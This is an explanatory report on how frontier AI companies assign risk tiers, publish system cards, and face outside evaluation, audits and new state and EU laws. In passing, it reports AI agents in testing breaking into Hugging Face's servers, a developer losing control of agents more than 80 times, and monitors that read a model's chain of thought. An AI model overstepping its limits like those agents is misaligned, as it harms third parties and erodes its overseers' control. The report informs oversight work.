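# Independent safety audits and system cards for high-risk AI models

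## Risk tiers, system cards and outside assessment

The leading AI companies test each new model before release for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. Most of them then assign the model a risk tier, a level on the company's own scale for how much severe harm the model could enable. A higher tier commits the company to stronger safeguards, which range from training the model to refuse certain requests to protecting its files from theft. The company releases the model with a system card, a document that reports the tests, the tier, the safeguards and the reasons for release. Outside evaluators also test some models or check part of the company's evidence, but the company defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model.

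### Why companies sort models into tiers

For years, a developer could defend releasing a model by pointing to what it did badly. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence to release them, but that it expected this to end soon. Once a model can do real damage, the case for release has to rest on safeguards. Safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, so a company that waits until launch week to decide how many it needs will be tempted to require few. A risk tier sets the requirement in advance. The company names an ability (a capability threshold), tests for it, and must apply a stated set of protections if the model has it.

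A company sets out the thresholds and the protections in a policy called its safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development of a model.

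Companies base the thresholds on threat models, which describe plausible ways a model's abilities could lead to catastrophe. OpenAI, for instance, tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bad medical advice and biased answers therefore don't affect the tier, and a model in a low tier may still do plenty of ordinary harm.

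### The tiers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI defines two risk tiers, High for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for models that could open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic used to rank its protections by numbered AI Safety Levels. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists separate thresholds, including one for known types of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), one for novel types (CB-2) and one for automated AI research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical capability levels" and, below some of them, "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

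| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (critical levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2: substitutes for the few world-leading specialists whom a novel weapon would otherwise require | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
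| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
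| AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | Acceleration: its use speeds AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

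Tiers in different companies' system cards are not directly comparable, because the companies cover different risks and set different thresholds. Google has a critical level for large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, whereas OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them. For AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's lower tier, High, if it performs like a good research assistant, but it reaches Anthropic's only threshold if it could come close to replacing the whole research staff. A model could therefore be rated High at OpenAI well before it reached Anthropic's threshold.

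The companies' obligations under the tiers differ even more. At High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and, for biological and cyber abilities, safeguards against misuse before outside release. A High cyber rating also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before OpenAI uses the model widely in-house. At Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections a model needs, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

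Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the industry should do. For CB-1, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers (smaller models that screen for weapons-related content), checks on the users it exempts from them, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. For CB-2, it extends protections at least as strong to more uses and sends policymakers recommendations for detecting the most likely threats. At the AI research threshold, it plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its own AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and published reports with outside review. Its recommendations for the industry go further. At CB-2 and the research threshold, it recommends security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND, but it does not commit to meeting these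 recommendations on its own.

Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed if it has clear evidence that it holds a significant lead with a model past the research threshold, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections of their own. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic argues that a developer who pauses while others continue may leave the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it makes the promise depend on rivals, and an outsider can hold Anthropic to it only by knowing what Anthropic knows about them.

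Google recommends a security level for each critical level. Before general release, it also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not name, decides whether it is. Google may consider whether other companies' models already offer the same ability with weaker protections, so one developer's poor safeguards can make it easier for another to justify a release.

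Deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold takes some judgment. Google runs "early warning" evaluations and sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, so that a model does not pass a critical level unnoticed between assessments, but it acknowledges that its risk assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Companies also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic reworded its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research while overall progress stayed level. These changes may well be improvements, and the company logs them publicly,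 but readers need to know which version of a threshold was used to interpret a claim that a model falls below it.

### System cards, model cards and risk reports

The system card developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to attach a short document to each trained model, stating its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people and under different conditions. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. System cards now cover both the model and the filters and other protections around it, and developers use them to argue for the model's release as well as to describe it.

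A risk report is a longer, periodic assessment of the risk from a company's models and practices. Anthropic, which has used this format the most, publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and some that only its staff use, and it has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Unlike a system card, which comes out with one model and can go out of date with the next, a risk report can cover risks that build up across several models or arise inside the company before any release. Google has published separate framework reports on single models, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

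These public documents all condense a larger internal file. Samadi (2026) writes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that the reader of a card may see the outcome but not all the evidence that led to it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) likewise found that companies can give few details about how they reached their test results.

### One model from test to release

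In early August 2026, OpenAI's own evaluations of its unreleased model Astra showed large advances in coding and hacking. According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff weighed these results and expert assessments, and concluded on August 6 that they could not rule out the Critical tier for cybersecurity. Earlier models had reached no higher than the High tier.

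OpenAI then moved work on Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a stolen copy. It also set up monitors that read the model's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem) and can trigger an interruption of risky activity. It paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls, but did not halt development entirely, as the framework requires for models in the Critical tier. OpenAI had not ruled out that Astra belonged in that tier, but had not placed it there either, and the company chose its own response to this intermediate case.

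In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI cited Astra's possible rating and a separate July incident, in which other OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, as reasons for stronger safeguards. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

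Outside evaluators tested the model between its first rating and its release. OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organizations on the testing. One evaluator was SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology. NPR reported that SecureBio had agreed on five business days with Astra but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had.

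On September 1, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model in that tier. It began the release two days later, a course it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. A system card also appears at the release stage. This timing matters for outside scrutiny because evaluators may briefly see a model while their findings can still affect its release, but the public gets the company's full argument only after the company has made its decision.

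OpenAI has since added more decision points. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, and it held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

### Evaluation, review and audit

People use "audit" loosely for almost any outside look at an AI model. Three activities are worth keeping apart, because they support different conclusions.

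An evaluation, such as SecureBio's work on Astra, tests what a model can do or tends to do. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to generalize the results much beyond the settings of the test. Even a good evaluation doesn't show whether the company follows its own rules.

In a review of evidence, outsiders read a company's tests and reasoning and judge whether they support its conclusion. Anthropic plans this kind of review for its risk reports. Reviewers get a version of the report with few or no redactions and publish their view of the analysis, including any disagreement. Anthropic requires a review only when the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusion themselves. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times.

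In the stricter sense of the term, an audit requires an independent body to check, using non-public information, whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. Anthropic commissions something close to this about once a year, when a third party assesses whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. But the reviewers assess procedure, not outcomes, so the company could pass even if its estimate of risk were badly wrong. An audit's assurance level, meaning how much confidence its conclusion deserves, depends on the auditor's access, time and methods.

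### Three kinds of access

Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. This can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find the ability is weaker evidence that it is absent, since a better prompt or better tools might have brought it out. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the full chain of thought or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator study the model's weights and internal activity, or train the model further to check for abilities that its refusals hide.

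A tester with a model's weights may still not know how the company trained the model or what the company's monitors have flagged. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that give four outside assessors access to the company as well as its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the assessors can see model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo Research, one of the four, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

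### Who the outside evaluators are

Governments run some outside assessments. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023 in areas relevant to national security and public safety. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. These institutes can draw on government expertise in weapons and cyber operations that private testers may lack.

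Research groups, most of them nonprofits, do much of the remaining work. METR studies how far models can act on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers. Transluce builds methods for examining model behavior, and SecureBio covers biology. Commercial firms also do some of this work, such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

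An outside evaluator can still depend on the company whose models it evaluates. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them, as NPR reported. An evaluator that annoys a developer risks losing the access it needs for its work. Anthropic recognizes this problem in its criteria for reviewers, which exclude organizations with a financial interest in the company and advise against teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with AI developers.

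### What would count as public oversight

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this standard, public oversight of an AI company exists to the extent that outsiders learn what the company did, can question and judge it, and can expect it to face consequences if it did badly. A delayed release or a lost customer would count as a consequence, just as a fine would, provided that it follows from the judgment.

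A detailed system card helps readers learn about a model, but they cannot demand a test that the company left out. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement may be able to request that test but not publish the result. Even under Anthropic's external review, which gives outsiders unusual freedom to investigate and object, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Nothing in the policy obliges them to change course when a reviewer disagrees.

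## What laws and pledges require

A company writes its own safety framework and can revise it or interpret it in its own favor. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union limit that freedom, or soon will, by requiring the largest developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. Some of these laws also penalize a company for breaking its own framework. Only Illinois requires developers to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2028. The US federal government relies on a voluntary accord.

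### From pledge to law

Safety frameworks spread through a voluntary pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

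The pledge was much weaker on outside scrutiny. Signatories had to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others took part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by stating that it had involved no one. No one could punish a company that broke the pledge. By METR's count, fewer companies had published a framework by December 2025 than had signed the pledge.

California took up the same idea in SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public, so SB 53 made the frameworks compulsory. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois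 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes all three laws as versions of one template.

### Whom the laws cover

Lawmakers need to define which companies a law covers before anyone has tested a model, so they set thresholds using quantities a company can calculate. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough measure of its ability. The other is annual revenue, which lawmakers use to exempt small companies from the heavier duties. The EU AI Act (2024) sets its compute threshold at a tenth of the American one and has no revenue threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice (2025) explains how companies can comply with the Act.

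| Law | Covers | Company publishes | Goes only to government | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical incidents, within 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
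| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds | Much the same as in California | Incidents, within 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Same thresholds | Much the same as in California, plus audit results | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents, within 72 hours | Annual independent audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
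| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (deadlines in 2028 and 2029) | Auditors, not developers | Nothing; the state publishes its criteria and a registry of auditors | Auditors' annual reports on their methods and funding | The state vets auditors, but no developer has to hire one | Loss of designation or registration; referral for enforcement |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk | Serious incidents; under the Code, the full framework and model report | Under the Code, external evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

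The penalties differ far more than the disclosure duties. Europe could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so it would have to prove 600 violations to reach the same sum.

### What California learns, and what the public learns

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, so a framework limited to harms on that scale would leave out some that the law covers.

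California law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it handles ten matters, including its capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from using models in-house. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can meet this second requirement. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

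California gets some information that the public does not. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers also report "critical safety incidents" to the office. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries and reports. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report on the incidents, using only anonymized, combined information.

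The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident would probably count only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and had done so outside a test designed to provoke deception. Developers may therefore not have to report many of the warning signs that regulators would most like to see early.

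SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check a framework or a system card. The framework must describe how the company approaches third-party assessment, but the law sets no minimum amount. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It also protects employees who are responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Those employees may be the state's best source of information, since they can see the internal records that a system card is based on.

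Smaller developers of frontier models have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the clause on civil penalties covers only large developers. So a startup that trained a very powerful model and hid an incident would not face the $1 million fine.

### The first audit requirement

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), also lists rules for the auditor's access, record-keeping and the publication of results.

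Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. They have 72 hours to do so, or 24 if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the law. Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), notes that the delay gives developers time to fit the new duties into the compliance programs they are building for California and New York. But until 2028, developers can release models without a legally required audit.

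A compliance audit, like the yearly procedural review that Anthropic commissions, largely checks whether the developer wrote a framework and followed it, not whether the framework's thresholds are low enough.

California has instead started with criteria for auditors. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (2026), the office of State Senator Jerry McNerney presented his SB 813 as the first framework in the nation for independent assessments of AI risk. SB 813 (2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. However, the law expressly does not require any developer to hire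 one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a recognized standard is relevant in court but not conclusive.

Its companion, AB 1405 (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Auditors must be free of financial ties that would impair their judgment, and may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, which would have been a stronger safeguard against auditors going easy on a future employer. The audit report goes to the audited company.

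Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. That seems right, and it explains why the laws matter even though they require nothing of developers. If a state required audits before it could tell good auditors from bad ones, many of the audits would probably be bad.

### What Europe asks for before release

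The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice gives the detail, particularly in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show that it complies in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

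Signatories send their full framework and a model report for each covered model to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. The model report explains the evaluations, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the company puts the model on the European market, though in some cases the company may send an interim version first and complete it within 15 business days. The AI Office receives a more detailed argument for release than the public does. Under SB 53, California receives no comparable file on a released model.

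The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test a model, in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is sensible while good evaluators are scarce, but a company that offers poor terms will also struggle to find evaluators.

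Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and the model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### Whether a risk tier triggers a legal duty

None of these laws ties a duty to a named risk tier such as OpenAI's High or Critical. Once a model and its developer pass the compute and revenue thresholds, SB 53 applies the same way however the company rates the model's risk. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, but under SB 53 that rating alone did not require the company to commission an outside test, notify the state or wait.

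A model's risk tier matters indirectly under SB 53. The law requires a large developer to define its own thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and to comply with the framework that contains them. OpenAI writes its own framework and decides which tier a model falls in, but if it rated a model Critical and left out a protection that the framework requires at that tier, the attorney general could seek a penalty.

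This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking a precise commitment, while a vague one is hard to break. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 does not require the new version to be as strict. Anthropic's policy separates firm commitments from recommendations for the whole industry, which limits what a regulator could hold the company to, whatever its reasons for the division.

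The European Code gives tiers a somewhat larger role. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is. But each company still sets its own tiers. A company's own findings can also qualify its model as similarly safe or safer, which exempts the company from using external evaluators and publishing a summary.

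### The White House Accord and Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, so a company could dismiss its auditor or ignore the auditor's findings without breaking a law. OpenAI and Anthropic have also pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies.

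The accord goes further than the Seoul pledge in one respect, because it includes an outside auditor and does not let a company go without one by explaining why. It is weaker than Illinois's law, which lets the attorney general sue.

Congress has not enacted the FRONTIER Act or any other federal audit requirement. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie writes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026) that several bipartisan proposals would mandate independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment, and ways to shut down dangerous systems. The November elections improved the proposals' chances, but passage is not certain. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who favors binding rules, estimates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026) that an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding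 a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be hard to reach without weakening the rules.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of an SB 53 violation. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehavior at that tier and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods.

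The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. Before a court could find a breach, it would have to decide what the company's policy meant, and the company would be the main witness. The Midas Project could not sue for a penalty itself, because only the attorney general can do so under SB 53.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. His office alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit claims public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both claims rest on general laws much older than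 SB 53. A breach of another statute can support an unfair competition claim, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

The older laws give the state stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides for fines but not for an order to change how a company tests its models. Bonta is asking for such orders, any profits OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported cases are not confirmed attacks. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

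In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI published after the attack. Bonta alleges that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. If he is right, the state still lacked full information after more than ten months of SB 53, even about a company based in San Francisco.

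The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can start by requesting documents and information, and it can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers go well beyond those in SB 53.

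### "Trust but verify" and the objections to it

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach in SB 53. It argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma because AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong methods, but waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed. SB 53 lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices. In return, they must disclose evidence that government can use to check their claims and write better laws later. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before SB 53 passed.

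This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but a less convincing description of SB 53, which relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect a model or demand the tests behind a system card. Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step and that California needs stronger capacity for evaluation. Some contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the outcome. One writer went to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI.

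On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed stronger verification. Under his recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also order a model shut down in an emergency. These would be large changes because companies would no longer choose the standard that auditors hold them to. The recommendations are not law. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (2026), Wiblin notes that the legislature returns on December 7 and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

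Business groups have objected that auditors are not ready for this role. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. She warned that a registry without standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. His comparison fits the goal of AI auditing better than its current state. SB 813 partly addresses Bennett's concern by having California develop criteria before anyone relies on a designated auditor, but Illinois's audits will begin in the same month those criteria are due.

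Cost is another objection. An analysis for the California Legislature of an earlier version of AB 1405 quotes a warning that coordinating overlapping responsibilities could make the law more expensive to carry out. Developers could also end up paying for similar audits in several states. Lawmakers have tried to reduce the burden. Illinois's revenue threshold limits its audit requirement to companies that can afford it, and SB 813 requires the agency to accept existing audits and reports that meet substantially similar requirements.

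A full account of how a company tests its models for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, and a detailed description of its security could help a thief. Companies also want to keep their methods from competitors. SB 53 makes allowances for these concerns in its redaction rules and its exemption from public records law.

Supporters of audits reply that secrecy is a reason to have them, since someone independent should read the evidence that the public cannot safely read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore calls for deep, secure access for auditors. Technical methods may also help. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points to work by Trask and colleagues on "double blind" evaluations, which address both sides' need to protect confidential material during an audit. This reply counters the claim that audits must expose secrets, but it requires the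 public to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see. That makes it very important that the auditor is independent and that its conclusions are published, and AB 1405 requires independence but not publication.

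## What an audit would have to establish

An auditor can spend three weeks sending prompts to one model, or several years inside the company that built it. Both audits may report that they found no serious problem, so readers need to know how much work each involved. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes a system for telling them. It sets out the risks an audit should cover, argues that auditors should examine whole companies, and defines four levels of confidence in the result.

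Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that advocates such audits. Several of his co-authors work for organizations that could carry them out, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical problems well, but they also have an interest in seeing audits adopted. Not every co-author endorses every claim.

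### Auditing the whole company

Under the proposal, auditors would verify a company's claims, such as that it tested a model with its safeguards switched off. They would also judge the company's practices against laws, industry norms and its own safety framework. Judging those practices is difficult because existing laws contain few substantive standards.

Audits would cover four categories of risk:

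- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, fraud and the development of weapons.
- **Unintended behavior**, which ranges from a system that deletes critical files to one that resists human control.
- **Information security**, including the theft of model weights and customer data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or a chatbot's role in self-harm.

Brundage and his co-authors compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms. The list covered all of them except those that involved no frontier system or did not cause very significant harm. It leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, but it is still much broader than the companies' risk tiers. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers the list's social category.

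The case for auditing companies instead of models is that a model's behavior accounts for only part of the risk. A company can also cause harm with a model it never releases, have its weights stolen, or ignore its own release rules under deadline pressure. Auditors would therefore examine the company's models and the software around them, its governance, and its computing hardware. Checking the hardware can reveal activity that no one mentioned. If a company can't explain what a large share of its chips were used for, it may have trained a model that the auditors haven't seen, or it may not know enough about its own operations.

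### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four forms of it.

*Portfolio blindness* means checking the most visible system and missing a riskier one. Companies also have research models, partner previews, versions adapted for single customers, and in-house tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the main chatbot is well protected while employees use a stronger model with fewer controls. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, so an audit of only the company's public products would not have covered them.

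*Configuration drift* makes audit findings go out of date. After the audit, a company might connect the same model to a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some users' requests to a different model. These changes may alter the risk even though the model's weights stay the same. Brundage and his co-authors want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. That requires automated monitoring and agreement on how big a change must be to count. The field doesn't have that agreement yet.

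Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack in an ordinary chat, yet carry out much of one when other software lets it use tools in sequence for hours. Conversely, a model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. An auditor who tested only the model would misjudge the risk in both cases.

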